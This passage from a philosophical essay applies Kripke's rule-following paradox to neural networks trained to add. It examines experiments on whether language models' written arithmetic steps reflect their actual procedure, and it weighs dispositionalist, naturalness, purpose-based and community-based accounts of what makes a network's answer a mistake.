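Yan and colleagues found that several small models did worse when the prompt gave them a correct method, which one might expect to help if their own method was unreliable. With rules and examples in the prompt, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that Phi-4 judged correct on carrying fell from 74% to an average of 45% over three versions of the prompt. Asking the model to explain its own approach before it added left the share almost unchanged, at 72%.

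Barman and colleagues tested this more directly by checking each step. Their prompt gave the model a recursive rule, one that it applies repeatedly to its own results. At each step, the model adds the last digits of the two numbers and any carry. It puts the last digit of the result in front of the answer so far, keeps the new carry and removes the last digit from both numbers. When no digits remain in either number, it writes any final carry in front of the answer and stops. The model had to write out the state after every step and then give the sum.

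There were 100 random sums at each length. Using the supplied rule, and with its built-in reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums and 39% of 35-digit sums right. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero over the same range. The rule helped Qwen3-32B with long numbers. Without it, the model got 26% of 35-digit sums right when it answered at once and 14% when it worked through them in its own way. For the other models, the rule gave worse results than the better of those two methods at nearly every length.

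In its written steps, Qwen3-32B rarely followed the rule, even when its answer was right. According to the main results, only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct steps. According to an appendix, no execution was correct even under more lenient scoring, which seems to conflict with that number. Either way, most of the right answers came with faulty steps.

Barman and colleagues give the example of 55900 + 40560:

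| Step | Digits left to add | Correct carry and answer so far | Qwen3-32B's carry and answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5590 and 4056 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 | 559 and 405 | 0 and 60 | 0 and 00 |
| 3 | 55 and 40 | 1 and 460 | 0 and 000 |
| 4 | 5 and 4 | 0 and 6460 | 0 and 0000 |
| 5 | none | 0 and 96460 | 0 and 00000 |
| 6 | none | already finished | 1 and 00000 |

The model removed the right digits at every step but wrote a zero each time instead of the digit it should have calculated. Its last line would give 100000, but the model then gave the correct sum, 96460.

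Across all the lengths tested, Qwen3-32B removed the digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps but wrote the correct new digit in only 14%. It wrote the correct carry in 49% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result given by the last line it wrote.

### Whether written steps show the procedure

When a model's answer doesn't follow from its written steps, those steps can't be the whole procedure that produced it. In the example, Qwen3-32B must have worked out 96460 in some other way, probably when it wrote the final answer, since the original numbers were still in the prompt. Even so, the model did better on long numbers with the steps than without them, although most of the digits and carries in them were wrong. Listing the remaining digits in order may have helped it find the right columns.

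Correct steps followed by a correct answer are better evidence, but the model may not have used the steps to get the answer. A model that can add five-digit numbers without writing steps might produce the steps and the answer separately. Longer sums are a better test. If a model almost always fails on 50-digit sums when it answers at once, but succeeds when it writes correct steps first, the steps very probably contribute to the answer.

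Testers can also replace one carry in the model's working with a wrong value and let the model continue from there. If the later digits change as the false carry requires, the model is using what it wrote. If it still gives the correct sum, it has either ignored that step or noticed the mistake. This test applies the idea of activation patching to text, so it doesn't require access to the weights.

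How well the steps match the answer seems to depend on the task as well as the model. Barman and colleagues also gave models an explicit rule for geometry questions, such as whether three points lie on one line. Qwen3-32B answered 62.0% of these correctly, and nearly all its correct answers had sound steps. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly but gave sound steps for only 17.6%. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so a model could often be right by guessing. Qwen3-32B's steps were reliable in geometry but mostly wrong when it added numbers, so testers need to check the steps on the task they are judging.

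Even when a model uses the steps it writes, they describe only part of its procedure. A line such as "9 + 5 = 14, write 4, carry 1" doesn't show how the network found 14. It may have used a collection of heuristics like the one in Llama3-8B. The model could still add numbers of any length, as long as it gets each step right, copies the digits accurately and has room to write every step. In the experiment with the recursive rule, replies were limited to 7,168 tokens and each line repeated the remaining digits of both numbers, so even a model that followed the rule perfectly would have run out of space on long enough numbers.

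## Whether a network's dispositions settle which rule it follows

Testers can find out what a network answers to a given sum, and sometimes how it gets the answer, but they can't tell from either whether the answer is a mistake under the network's own rule. One philosophical theory would solve this problem by making the rule depend entirely on dispositions. A disposition is a property that consists in how a thing would respond under given conditions, such as a glass's fragility, which is its tendency to break when struck. If the theory were true of networks, anyone who knew what a network would answer to every sum would also know its rule.

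Kripke argued against this theory, and philosophers have since proposed and criticized revised versions of it. Their arguments are about people, except for Kripke's remarks on machines, so applying them to a trained network goes beyond what these philosophers claimed.

### Kripke's three objections

According to simple dispositionalism, someone means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer every question of the form "x + y = ?" with the sum. This rules out quus as Kripke first defined it. The woman in his story had never added 68 and 57, but she was disposed to answer 125, whereas quus gives 5.

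Kripke's first objection, the finitude problem, is that her dispositions don't cover all numbers. Some numbers are so long that she would die before the questioner finished reading them to her. Kripke therefore redefines quus so that it agrees with addition for all numbers small enough for her to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for larger ones. Her dispositions fit the new quus just as well as they fit addition. Guardo (2021) points out in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* that the problem doesn't depend on her having only finitely many dispositions, since she could have infinitely many and still have none about the largest numbers.

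The second objection is the error problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function like addition without the carrying, and 28 is correct. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, makes the same point about words. Someone who is disposed to call certain cows "horse" on dark nights would, on this theory, mean "horse or cow". The theory also seems to make error impossible, because whatever answer a person is disposed to give is the right one.

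Kripke's third objection concerns normativity. If I mean addition, I should answer 125 to 68 + 57 if I want to keep to what I meant, but it doesn't follow that I will, since I may be tired or careless. Philosophers disagree about how much this "should" involves, and some deny that meaning creates any obligations. Boghossian interprets it modestly, as the claim that a meaningful expression has conditions of correct use, which a theory of meaning has to account for. That is enough to raise the problem for a network, even if a network has no obligations, because a list of what it will answer doesn't include a standard for judging the answers.

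### A limit of capacity or a different rule

Suppose a network has trained on sums of 1 to 20 digits and gets all of them right. It has room for 200 characters for the question and answer together, which is enough to add numbers of up to 65 digits. It always outputs the most probable next character, so it always gives the same answer to the same question. But when either number has more than 20 digits, it adds only the last 20 digits of each. For example, if one number is 1 followed by twenty zeros and the other is 7, it answers 7.

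This failure falls under the error problem, like Smith's forgotten carries, because the network has a definite but wrong answer to a 21-digit sum. The finitude problem concerns sums that have no answer, such as those too long for the woman in Kripke's story. It arises for this network only at 66 digits, where the sum no longer fits.

A second network might fail at 21 digits because the computer runs out of memory, and a third because the computer rounds its intermediate results and the rounding errors build up. Testers can separate these cases by keeping the weights the same and changing the computer:

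| Cause of failure at 21 digits | With more memory | With more precise arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No room for the whole sum | Correct | Still wrong |
| Rounding errors | Still wrong | Correct |
| Adds only the last 20 digits | Still wrong | Still wrong |

The grid-based networks of Papazov and colleagues ran out of computer memory, and rounding errors affected the counting network in *Rational Transductors*. Both problems were limits of capacity, since the weights contained a working procedure. A network that adds only the last 20 digits follows a different rule, at least in the sense that its weights define a different function.

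A person has no equivalent of the saved weights, so it is much harder to say what her brain would compute if it had more memory. Even for networks, the test doesn't settle every case. If attention weakens as a sum gets longer, neither change to the computer will help, yet it seems natural to say the network is carrying out the same procedure less reliably. A network could also learn to depend on rounding and fail when the arithmetic is more precise. We would then have to decide whether the rounding was a limit on the network's procedure or part of it.

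### A perfect follower of its rival rule

Simple dispositionalism implies that the network in the example follows the rule "add the last 20 digits", and that 7 and all its other answers are correct under that rule. The same reasoning applies to any network that always gives the same answer to the same question. Shintani's small network, which got some of its own training sums wrong, would perfectly follow a rule that makes exceptions for those sums. Even a network with random starting weights would follow some rule without mistakes. Training would then only replace one perfectly followed rule with another, and would never correct an error.

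In Smith's case, this sort of result counts against the theory because we have other reasons to think that he means addition. For example, he will probably withdraw his answer if someone shows him the missing carry. We have no such evidence about the network in the example. Its trainers wanted it to add, but that is a fact about the trainers rather than the network. We therefore can't reject the theory's conclusion just by insisting that the network obviously means addition.

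The verdict correctly describes the function the network computes. But calling the network a perfect follower of the rule suggests that it could have done worse, which simple dispositionalism rules out. If the network had been disposed to answer 8 instead of 7, it would, on this theory, have been following a different rule, under which 8 was correct.

The error problem therefore refutes simple dispositionalism as an account of what makes an answer a mistake, but it doesn't show that the network was following addition and made an error. The network may instead compute a function without following any rule in Kripke's sense, and its answer may be a mistake only by the standards of the people who use the network.

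### Kripke on machines

Kripke rejects the reply that a machine escapes these objections because its designer can build the rule into it. The lecture outline *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation* summarises his two reasons, which are that a machine is finite and that it can break.

A physical machine can accept numbers only up to some length, so its behaviour fits addition and the redefined quus equally well. A gear might also slip, but we can call that a breakdown only if we know what the designer meant the machine to compute. If the designer wanted the gear to slip at exactly that point, the machine is working correctly. Nothing in the machine itself determines whether it has broken down. Its program doesn't settle the question either, because the sceptic can ask what makes the program's symbols mean what we take them to mean.

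We can at least recognise some breakdowns in a network. If a memory fault changes one of the weights, engineers can discover it by comparing the weights with a saved copy. But treating the copy as the standard is their decision. If the change made the network better at long sums, they might keep it and call it an improvement.

When the network fails at 21 digits, the computer is doing exactly what the saved weights require, so the failure isn't a breakdown of this kind. Anyone who calls it a malfunction must be comparing it with what the trainers wanted. Kripke's argument may apply even more strongly here than to an ordinary machine, because nobody worked out the network's weights the way a calculator's designer works out a mechanism for carrying. The trainers chose sums that fit both addition and the rival rule, then let training set the weights.

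### Extending a disposition to numbers out of reach

Simon Blackburn responded to the finitude problem in 1984 by pointing out that ordinary dispositions also cover infinitely many cases. A fragile glass would break if struck at any of countless places, including places it will never reach, such as Alpha Centauri. Blackburn argued that a person likewise has an extended disposition to answer sums that are too long for her to complete. The answer is the one she would get by repeating the procedures she is already disposed to use.

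Kripke had objected that nobody can tell what a person would say if she had enough extra brain matter to deal with enormous numbers. In 1989, Boghossian replied that we know how an ideal gas's volume would vary with pressure, even though we don't know everything that would be true of such a gas. He accepted that some idealisations are illegitimate, such as saying that a tortoise can overtake a hare because a much bigger and faster tortoise would. But since nobody had a general account of which idealisations are allowed, he thought it was up to Kripke to show that this one was not.

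By 2015, Boghossian had come to think the finitude problem was serious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his later argument, the glass could break on Alpha Centauri without any change to its physical make-up, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she now has the potential to become world champion.

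Some networks would need new parameters to add longer numbers, and others would not. The grid-based networks of Papazov and colleagues need a larger grid for a longer sum, but their weights stay the same. It seems reasonable to say that such a network is already disposed to add numbers too long for any existing computer. A transformer with a separate learned code for each position has no codes beyond its last position. Someone would have to supply new ones, and the transformer's answers would depend on which ones she chose.

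Blackburn's reply extends whatever disposition a network already has, so it doesn't show that the network that fails at 21 digits follows the addition rule. If that network goes on doing what it does now, it will add only the last 20 digits of ever longer numbers, as the rival rule requires.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that using a procedure already means following a rule, which is what dispositionalism was supposed to explain. This is less of a problem for a network, because we can describe the repetition in physical terms, as the computer applying the same weights again to the next symbols.

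Jared Warren developed a more detailed version of Blackburn's idea in 2020. Guardo explains it using column addition. An adult can answer some sums at once and work out others, such as 1,091 + 2,906, in several steps. She can't finish an extremely long sum, because she would die first. But she is still disposed to carry out each step, and these linked dispositions make up what Warren calls a composite disposition. Guardo imagines someone who adds so slowly that he won't live to reach the fourteenth column of a 15-digit sum, but who is still disposed to add the 1 and the 3 in that column.

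The network that fails at 21 digits seems to have the parts of a composite disposition to add. If testers give it the two digits of any column as a separate sum, it answers correctly. But it lacks the link between these parts, because it never adds the digits in the 21st column when they are part of a longer number. An outside program could pass it one column at a time and keep track of the carries, but the disposition to add would then belong to the network and the program together. Unlike Guardo's slow adder, the network also already has an answer to the whole sum. Warren uses composite dispositions to supply an answer where a person has none, but to make this network an adder, they would have to overrule the answer it gives.

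Other dispositionalists require less of the speaker. *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* counts only numbers the speaker could in principle grasp, and adds that addition must be the simplest function that fits. *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions* also weakens the requirement to give the sum of every pair of numbers. If the requirement covers every number that fits into the network's input, the network fails it at 21 digits. If it covers only numbers of up to 20 digits, the network passes, but its answers fit both addition and the rival rule, so we can choose between them only by asking which is simpler.

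### Dispositions as real properties

C. B. Martin and John Heil start from a different, realist view, on which a disposition is a property that a thing really has and not just a summary of what it would do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing can have a disposition without ever showing it. Something can also keep a disposition from showing without removing it. For example, a poison is disposed to kill even if an antidote saves the person who swallowed it.

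*Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* (2002), a doctoral thesis that draws on Martin and Heil, argues that a rule-following disposition causes a person's answers and so can't be identical to them. On this view, a person might be disposed to add numbers of any length, even though death or limited memory always stops her at some point. The thesis treats the finitude problem as a form of scepticism about induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. That seems to miss Kripke's point, because his sceptic asks which fact about the person rules out the redefined quus, not how anyone could discover that fact. A realist does better to answer that the disposition, as a real property of the person, rules it out. She then has to show that this property is a disposition to add and not to follow the new quus.

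Researchers can look for such a property in a network's weights. Some of the transformers that Newman and colleagues trained to translate commands may be an example. These transformers got longer outputs right only when the researchers blocked the end marker and chose where to cut the output. A realist could say that such a network was disposed to write longer outputs correctly all along, but that stopping too early had hidden this.

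But the weights that produce the end marker are part of the network too. One could equally say that the network was disposed to stop early and that the researchers prevented it. Interventions can show which part of a network causes which behaviour, but not which part is the rule and which is the obstacle. The thesis acknowledges that realism turns the error problem into the problem of identifying the right disposition without arguing in a circle, and it proposes to do this by forming scientific hypotheses. This works well for discovering mechanisms, but a hypothesis about what causes the answer 7 doesn't make that answer a mistake.

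### Stable answers in normal conditions

Warren answers the error problem by counting only some dispositions. Someone means addition if, in normal conditions, she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases and her answers are stable. Conditions are normal when nothing, such as alcohol or exhaustion, interferes with her thinking. Her answers are stable if, as she makes more attempts, the share that differ from the sum approaches zero. When a man forgets to carry in the 17th step of a long sum, Warren can call it a mistake because the man would carry there in normal conditions.

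This seems to be the right way to treat many human slips, but it is less clear how to apply it to a network. Suppose a network picks each character at random according to its probabilities, and answers 115 to 68 + 57 in 2% of runs. Its weights don't change between runs, so that share will stay near 2% however often testers repeat the question, and the network fails the stability condition. Testers could instead count the random choice as interference and always take the most probable character, which would make its answer of 125 stable.

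When a network always takes the most probable character, however, its wrong answers are just as stable as its right ones, so the network in the example answers 7 every time. Warren could avoid concluding that 7 is correct only if a 21-digit sum were not a normal condition. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, reports that Warren defines normal conditions by appeal to the situations in which people's cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. This explains, for instance, why oxygen doesn't count as interference. For a network, the nearest equivalent is the training data, which would make sums of up to 20 digits normal and longer ones abnormal.

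On that interpretation, the answer 7 no longer counts against addition. But then none of the network's answers to longer sums count, and its answers to shorter ones fit both rules. If we instead treat 21-digit sums as normal, because nothing is interfering with the network, then it follows the rival rule. So Warren's conditions don't make addition the network's rule on either interpretation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Warren's account is circular even for people. A person who gives the sum might mean addition and be right, or mean one of infinitely many other functions and be wrong. The description of normal conditions would have to rule out all the other functions to settle which she means, and it is hard to see how it could without stating that she means addition. A tester would make a similar mistake if they called sums of up to 20 digits normal because the network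 gets those right.

Boghossian argues more generally that dispositionalists can't describe conditions in which error is impossible. Someone might take a currawong for a magpie because she believes magpies look like that, or trusts someone who told her it was one. Since any number of beliefs could mislead her, a description of ideal conditions would have to exclude them all. That would require an account of what gives a belief its content, which is what the theory was meant to supply. The argument seems much weaker for a network trained only on sums. Engineers can specify its weights, the layout of the question and the precision of the arithmetic without mentioning beliefs or meanings. This avoids the circularity, but the network still answers 7 under those conditions.

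Berg shows that Warren's stability condition also allows odd rules, such as one that requires the sum on most attempts at a problem but requires 5 on every prime-numbered attempt. Prime-numbered attempts make up 25% of the first 100 but less than 8% of the first million, and their share continues to fall towards zero. Someone who always gives the sum therefore breaks the odd rule on a smaller and smaller share of attempts, so her answers are stable under that rule as well as under addition. For a network that never varies its answers, we could exclude the odd rule by allowing no exceptions. Warren can't do this for people, because he has to allow for slips. Allowing no exceptions would also mean that every such network again counts as following its own rule perfectly.

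Warren concedes that people may make errors even in normal conditions. Berg replies that an error has to be an error by some standard. If a person's dispositions in normal conditions set that standard, answers that result from them can't be wrong. So if people can make errors in normal conditions, something else must set the standard.

Guardo's own objection would apply even if Warren had found conditions in which people always give the sum. The same person is also disposed to give other answers when drunk or exhausted, and Guardo asks why her dispositions in Warren's conditions should determine what she means when these others do not. He compares the dispositionalist's claim with the claim that general knowledge is stored in a particular part of the brain. Neuroscientists can support the claim about storage with evidence from brain scans and from patients with brain damage, and can outline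 how the storage might work. In his view, dispositionalists have no comparable explanation of why their chosen dispositions should determine meaning.

The question also arises for networks whose answers depend on how people run them. One model that Kim and No trained handled long carry chains better when it started from the units than when it filled in the digits in order of confidence, with the same weights. A dispositionalist who thinks that only starting from the units reveals the model's rule has to explain why. If her reason is that this order gives the correct sums, she has already assumed that the rule is addition.

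## Simplicity, purpose and shared practice as standards for the rule

A network's dispositions determine what it will answer, but not which of its answers are mistakes. Philosophers have looked for a standard of correctness in addition itself, in the system's purpose, in the people around it, and in facts about meaning that nothing else explains. A useful test case for these proposals is a network that correctly adds numbers of up to 20 digits but uses only the last 20 digits of longer numbers, so it answers 7 to 10^20 + 7.

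### Addition as the more natural function

Formal measures of simplicity may help predict which rule a network will learn. David Lewis thought that something like simplicity also helps determine which rule a person means. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he defends what he calls the naive answer to Kripke's puzzle, which is that someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas someone who "quadds" (computes quus) starts doing something different. Nothing about the person constitutes an intention to do different things in different cases, so he concludes that she intends to add.

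This answer needs an objective difference between going on in the same way and changing. Lewis bases it on some properties being more natural than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, he holds that every set of possible objects, however mixed, has a property that belongs to exactly its members. Most of these properties mark no real resemblance. Being green is more natural than being "grue", which means being green before some date and blue from then on. Adding is less natural than having a certain electric charge, which is perfectly natural, but Lewis writes that "quadding is worse by a disjunction". Quadding gives the sum if the numbers are small or 5 if they aren't, and the disjunction is that "or".

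An interpretation of someone's thoughts also has to fit what causes them and what they lead her to do. Lewis argues that many perverse interpretations pass this test, because strange beliefs combined with strange desires can lead to ordinary actions. Naturalness counts against these interpretations but doesn't rule them out. If someone took up quaddition to tease philosophers, for example, it would be correct to interpret her as intending to quadd.

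Scholars disagree about how much weight Lewis gave to naturalness. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis’s Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson describes an orthodox reading, on which a predicate means the most natural property that more or less fits its use. Weatherson reports that Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this reading.

On the orthodox reading, Lewis's proposal works well for a network that adds correctly until the computer runs out of memory. The network's answers also fit functions that differ from addition only on numbers too long for any computer, but addition is more natural than those functions. The proposal also works well for scattered errors. If a network gets 999 sums in 1,000 right, a rule with a long list of exceptions fits its answers perfectly, but addition is so much more natural that we can call the exceptions mistakes.

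The network that adds only the last 20 digits is a harder case. Lewis allows some tradeoff between naturalness and fit, but nearly all numbers have more than 20 digits, so addition's naturalness would have to outweigh its disagreement with the network about nearly every sum. The rival rule also lacks the fault that Lewis found in quus, since it treats numbers of every length in the same way and so needs no "or". If it is less natural than addition, the reason is its arbitrary number, 20.

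According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian doubts that naturalness applies to mathematical functions. Natural properties explain why things are alike and figure in laws of nature, and he sees no obvious notion that covers both these properties and natural functions. We could instead call a function natural if it has a short definition, but the length of a definition depends on the language it is written in. Sud's *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* describes a similar dispute about whether the possible meanings of logical words can be more or less natural. Ted Sider is the best-known defender of the view that they can. Even if he is right, addition would need a separate argument.

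Kripke and Crispin Wright raise a different objection, about how we know what we mean. If simplicity made addition the rule, a person would apparently have to look for the simplest account of her past answers to find out what she means by "+". But she just knows that 125 fits what she means. The same objection seems to count against Lewis. It has little force for a small network, because a network trained only on sums outputs no statements about what it means, so there is no such knowledge to explain.

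### What the network was trained to do

Some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, have tried to explain meaning in terms of purposes that come from a history of selection. On such accounts, hearts are for pumping blood and not for making a thumping sound, because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping. A heart that doesn't pump is therefore defective. A purpose of this kind sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet, which dispositions don't do. Training resembles selection, so perhaps the answer 7 is a mistake because training selected the network for adding.

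Training, however, selects for a low loss, meaning few and small errors on the training data. On sums of up to 20 digits, the network that adds only the last 20 digits can have exactly the same loss as one that adds all the digits. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, could favour whichever rule needs smaller weights, but that might not be addition.

A defender of purposes can reply that a thing's purpose depends on what explains its past success. Every heart so far has fitted the description "pumps until the year 3000 and whistles after that", but the whistling doesn't help explain why animals have hearts. This is a good reply to quus, because the part of its definition that gives 5 never affected any answer in training. It is less convincing against "it adds the last 20 digits", which explains every success in training as well as "it adds" does. We could prefer the explanation that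 doesn't mention 20 because it is simpler, but then we would be choosing the rule by its simplicity rather than by the network's purpose.

The same difficulty arises for parts of a network. In the Neural GPUs that failed on long carries, the mechanism that passes carries was useful in training because it worked over short distances. We can't tell from that history whether its purpose was to pass carries any distance or only a short one.

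Selection can continue after training. Cho and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums. This favoured addition over rules that fail before 200 digits, but not over rules that fail only at 300 digits. Selecting on longer sums would raise this limit without removing it.

The trainers' intentions single out addition, if anyone's can. They wanted the network to add, so by their standard 7 is wrong. But suppose another group trains an identical network on the same short sums and wants only the last 20 digits of each answer, because its machines can store only 20. Its network has the same weights and also answers 7, which is correct by this group's standard. So the standard depends on something outside the network, and Kripke's sceptic can still ask what makes it true that the trainers mean addition.

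Purpose is even less clear for a language model that learns to predict text. If a web page contains "19 + 19 = 28", training on that page rewards the model for predicting 28. A developer may later train the model to give correct sums, but the first stage trains it to imitate what people write, including their mistakes.

In *Blind Rule-Following*, Boghossian (2012) distinguishes between following a rule and being open to assessment by it. A roulette player who bets everything on 36 because of a hunch may not be following any rule, but we can still criticise her belief as irrational. Similarly, we can use addition to mark a network's answers whether or not the network follows addition.

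Boghossian also says that a calculator adds if its programming gives it an internal version of the addition rule and this explains its answers. He requires people, but not calculators, to have reasons for their answers. Nobody programs addition into a network, so the explanation for its answers has to come from the weights it learned in training. In the example, those weights encode a procedure that ignores all but the last 20 digits. Addition therefore doesn't explain the answer 7, though it is still a good standard for judging whether that answer is correct.

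### Agreement with other people

Kripke's own response, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is to stop looking for the fact that the sceptic demands. He calls this a sceptical solution because he accepts that no such fact exists but denies that talk of meaning is therefore empty. He asks when people are entitled to say "Jones means addition" and what use it is to them, rather than what makes it true.

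People are entitled to say that Jones means addition by "plus", roughly, if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases. His wrong answers must also look like mistakes in a familiar procedure, unlike a bizarre answer such as 5 for 68 + 57. People depend on this kind of agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Kripke's example of a customer who gives a grocer a note that reads "five red apples". The grocer counts up to five, handing over an apple at each number, and the two can trade because they use the words in the same way.

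By this standard, the network that adds only the last 20 digits probably isn't adding. It agrees with us on a huge number of sums, but its answer of 7 when adding 7 to a hundred quintillion is bizarre. A network that loses a carry after 30 columns might still count as adding, because its mistake looks like one a person would make. Yet both networks fail systematically. Judging errors by how familiar they look makes sense for people, because they tend to go wrong in familiar ways, but it is a poor way to tell whether a network is adding.

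In the sceptical solution, other people in a community can also correct a speaker's errors. Kripke considers a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth. Nobody can disagree with Crusoe when he feels sure that a word applies, so whatever seems right to him is right.

During training, a program corrects the network by comparing its output with stored answers, but in the example no stored answer involves numbers longer than 20 digits. After training, the weights usually stay fixed. Barman and colleagues stress that an ongoing practice holds a human speaker to a rule, whereas a language model under test is judged only against a benchmark, which they call "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". They add that a practice settles which answers are correct but does not explain what ability produces them.

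The contrast is less sharp than this. People repair faulty benchmarks and retrain models that do badly on them. They also correct language models in conversation, and a model may withdraw a wrong sum when a user points out the missing carry. To show that it was responding to the reason and not just to the objection, the model would also have to keep a right answer when a user wrongly objected. Nunes and Antunes (2024) argue in *Machines of Meaning* that a machine could learn what symbols mean by interacting with a community that uses them, whether its members are people or other machines. A language model might come to take part in a practice this way, but a small network that only receives sums does not.

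Simon Blackburn objects that a community has the same problems as Crusoe. Its members' dispositions are finite, so they also fit some function that differs from addition only on numbers too large for anyone to add. And if whatever seems right to Crusoe is right, the same is true of the community. The community can still settle the network's case, because people can add 21-digit numbers and agree that 7 is wrong. But it can't distinguish addition from a function that differs from it only on numbers nobody will ever add.

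The sceptical solution may also be incoherent. Many philosophers take Kripke to be saying that "Jones means addition" doesn't state a fact but has some other use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there would still be correct and incorrect ways to use the sentence. Some fact must therefore determine which rules govern it, but the sceptical solution gives up facts of that kind.

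Paul Horwich avoids this problem by treating meaning as a fact about the community's dispositions. On his view, a person's words mean whatever they mean in her linguistic community. If a language model counted as a member of ours, its "+" would mean addition because ours does, and its wrong sums would be mistakes even if they followed a regular pattern. But Horwich would then have to explain what the community means by "+" in terms of the community's dispositions, which are also finite.

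### Meaning as a basic fact

Non-reductionists hold that no more basic fact explains what it is to mean addition. Kripke called this view desperate because it leaves the state of meaning addition mysterious. He couldn't see how a finite mind could contain a state that settles the answer to every possible sum.

Wright replied that ordinary intentions are like this. A landowner may intend to prosecute anyone who trespasses. That intention applies to any number of possible trespassers, although he hasn't thought about each of them. Colin McGinn added that lacking a theory of something isn't a good reason to doubt that it exists.

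Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, argues that meaning can't be a disposition, because a woman is disposed to answer 125 partly because she means addition, and a disposition can't explain itself. He mainly concludes that if natural facts alone determine what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. Those facts don't settle whether we mean addition or a function that differs from it only for numbers too large for us to process.

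This indeterminacy may be acceptable for a network. The weights explain why it is disposed to answer 125, so we don't need a further fact about what it means. If nothing settles whether such a network computes addition or a function that differs only on numbers too large for any computer to handle, that won't affect any answer it gives. The indeterminacy doesn't extend to 21-digit sums, because experiments can show what the network does with them.

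Some non-reductionists go further and deny that facts about meaning depend on any other facts. Two networks with the same weights and the same history could then differ in whether they meant addition, and no test could reveal the difference. Claudine Verheggen, also a non-reductionist, argues that having a language requires interacting with another person and with a world they share, because only this can make someone aware that she might be mistaken. A network trained only on sums has no such interactions, so on her view it would mean nothing by "+", and 7 would be a mistake only by our standards.

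### Whether finite success can show that a network has learned addition

Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to testing language models. They compare a model's training data to a person's past sums, which fit both addition and quus. Longer test sums don't remove the problem, because they only add another finite set of cases. They conclude that passing such tests never establishes by itself that a model has learned the rule.

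One reply is that training gives a model dispositions, which also cover new cases. Barman and colleagues answer that we would still need to know that these were dispositions to add and not to quadd. Another reply is that an inductive bias could favour addition. They ask where this bias would come from. They also note that transformers can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but that this doesn't show they can learn to follow new rules.

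They also consider learning in the limit, where a learner may revise a conclusion as evidence comes in. A tester could start by assuming that a network adds correctly at every length, and give this up at the first wrong answer. She would change her mind at most once and end up with the truth. Barman and colleagues object that such arguments assume that words keep the same meaning as the cases grow, which is what the sceptic disputes. But if testers can't assume that "sum" means the same at 21 digits as at 20, they can't say that a network fails at 21 digits either, and the researchers' own experiments would be pointless. A better objection is that the tester never knows whether she will still have to change her mind, because even after a million right answers the network could get the next sum wrong.

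(The appendix on this topic contains an error, though the main argument doesn't depend on it. It claims that a set is computable in the limit only if one program can list its members and another can list everything else. A counterexample is the set of programs that eventually stop. We can guess that a program never stops and change the guess if it does, but no program can list all the ones that run forever.)

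The argument also applies to people, who have all done only finitely many sums. By the same reasoning, no exam could establish that a child has learned addition. Barman and colleagues propose that people go beyond finite experience through abstraction, which replaces particular numbers with variables, and recursion, as in the addition rule they gave Qwen3-32B.

To test abstraction, researchers gave ten models 214 school word problems. For each problem, a model had to write a general formula and then apply it to a similar problem with new numbers. This test is useful because it separates stating a rule from applying it. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas. It solved 181 of the corresponding new problems when the numbers were ordinary, but only 90 when the researchers greatly extended their range.

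The appeal to abstraction and recursion doesn't answer the sceptic. Kripke imagines someone who says she adds two numbers by counting out two heaps of marbles, putting them together and counting them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which gives a different result for large heaps. He could raise the same doubt about a formula, or about an instruction to repeat a step until no digits remain. If success on a finite set of problems can't establish that a model has learned addition, it can't establish that the model has mastered abstraction or recursion either. Barman and colleagues offer these abilities only as a proposal, but they don't explain how any human or machine could meet the standard they apply to tests of addition.

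They also seem to confuse the question of what makes addition the rule with the question of what evidence shows that it is. They acknowledge that Kripke's argument differs from ordinary doubt about induction, and Kripke's sceptic grants that we know every relevant fact. But they ask how we could know that a disposition is a disposition to add, which is a question about evidence.

Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer another. Suppose a network's weights make it add correctly at every length, but a tester has tried only short sums. Which function the network computes is already settled, but she doesn't have enough evidence to identify it. More tests would help her, but they wouldn't show what makes the answer 7 a mistake.

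Finite evidence can settle which function a system computes if that evidence includes how the system works. A machine can add by working through aligned columns from right to left and remembering only whether there is a carry. If all 200 of its possible steps are correct and it repeats them exactly, it adds numbers of every length correctly. Showing that a network's weights implement this machine would prove that the network does too, provided the computer has enough memory. Barman and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds when the evidence is only test answers, but not for all finite evidence.

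Kripke's argument also does not predict that networks will fail on longer sums, because the training data fit other rules even when a network goes on to add correctly. Barman and colleagues suggest that it does when they describe the collapse in accuracy in their digit-length experiment. They concede that better position encoding, training on intermediate steps or tool use may help models with longer sums, and count this as consistent with their argument because such methods add something beyond finite use. If success and failure are both consistent with the argument, neither is evidence for it. The failures are evidence about particular models and how they were trained.

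### Exams and chip tests

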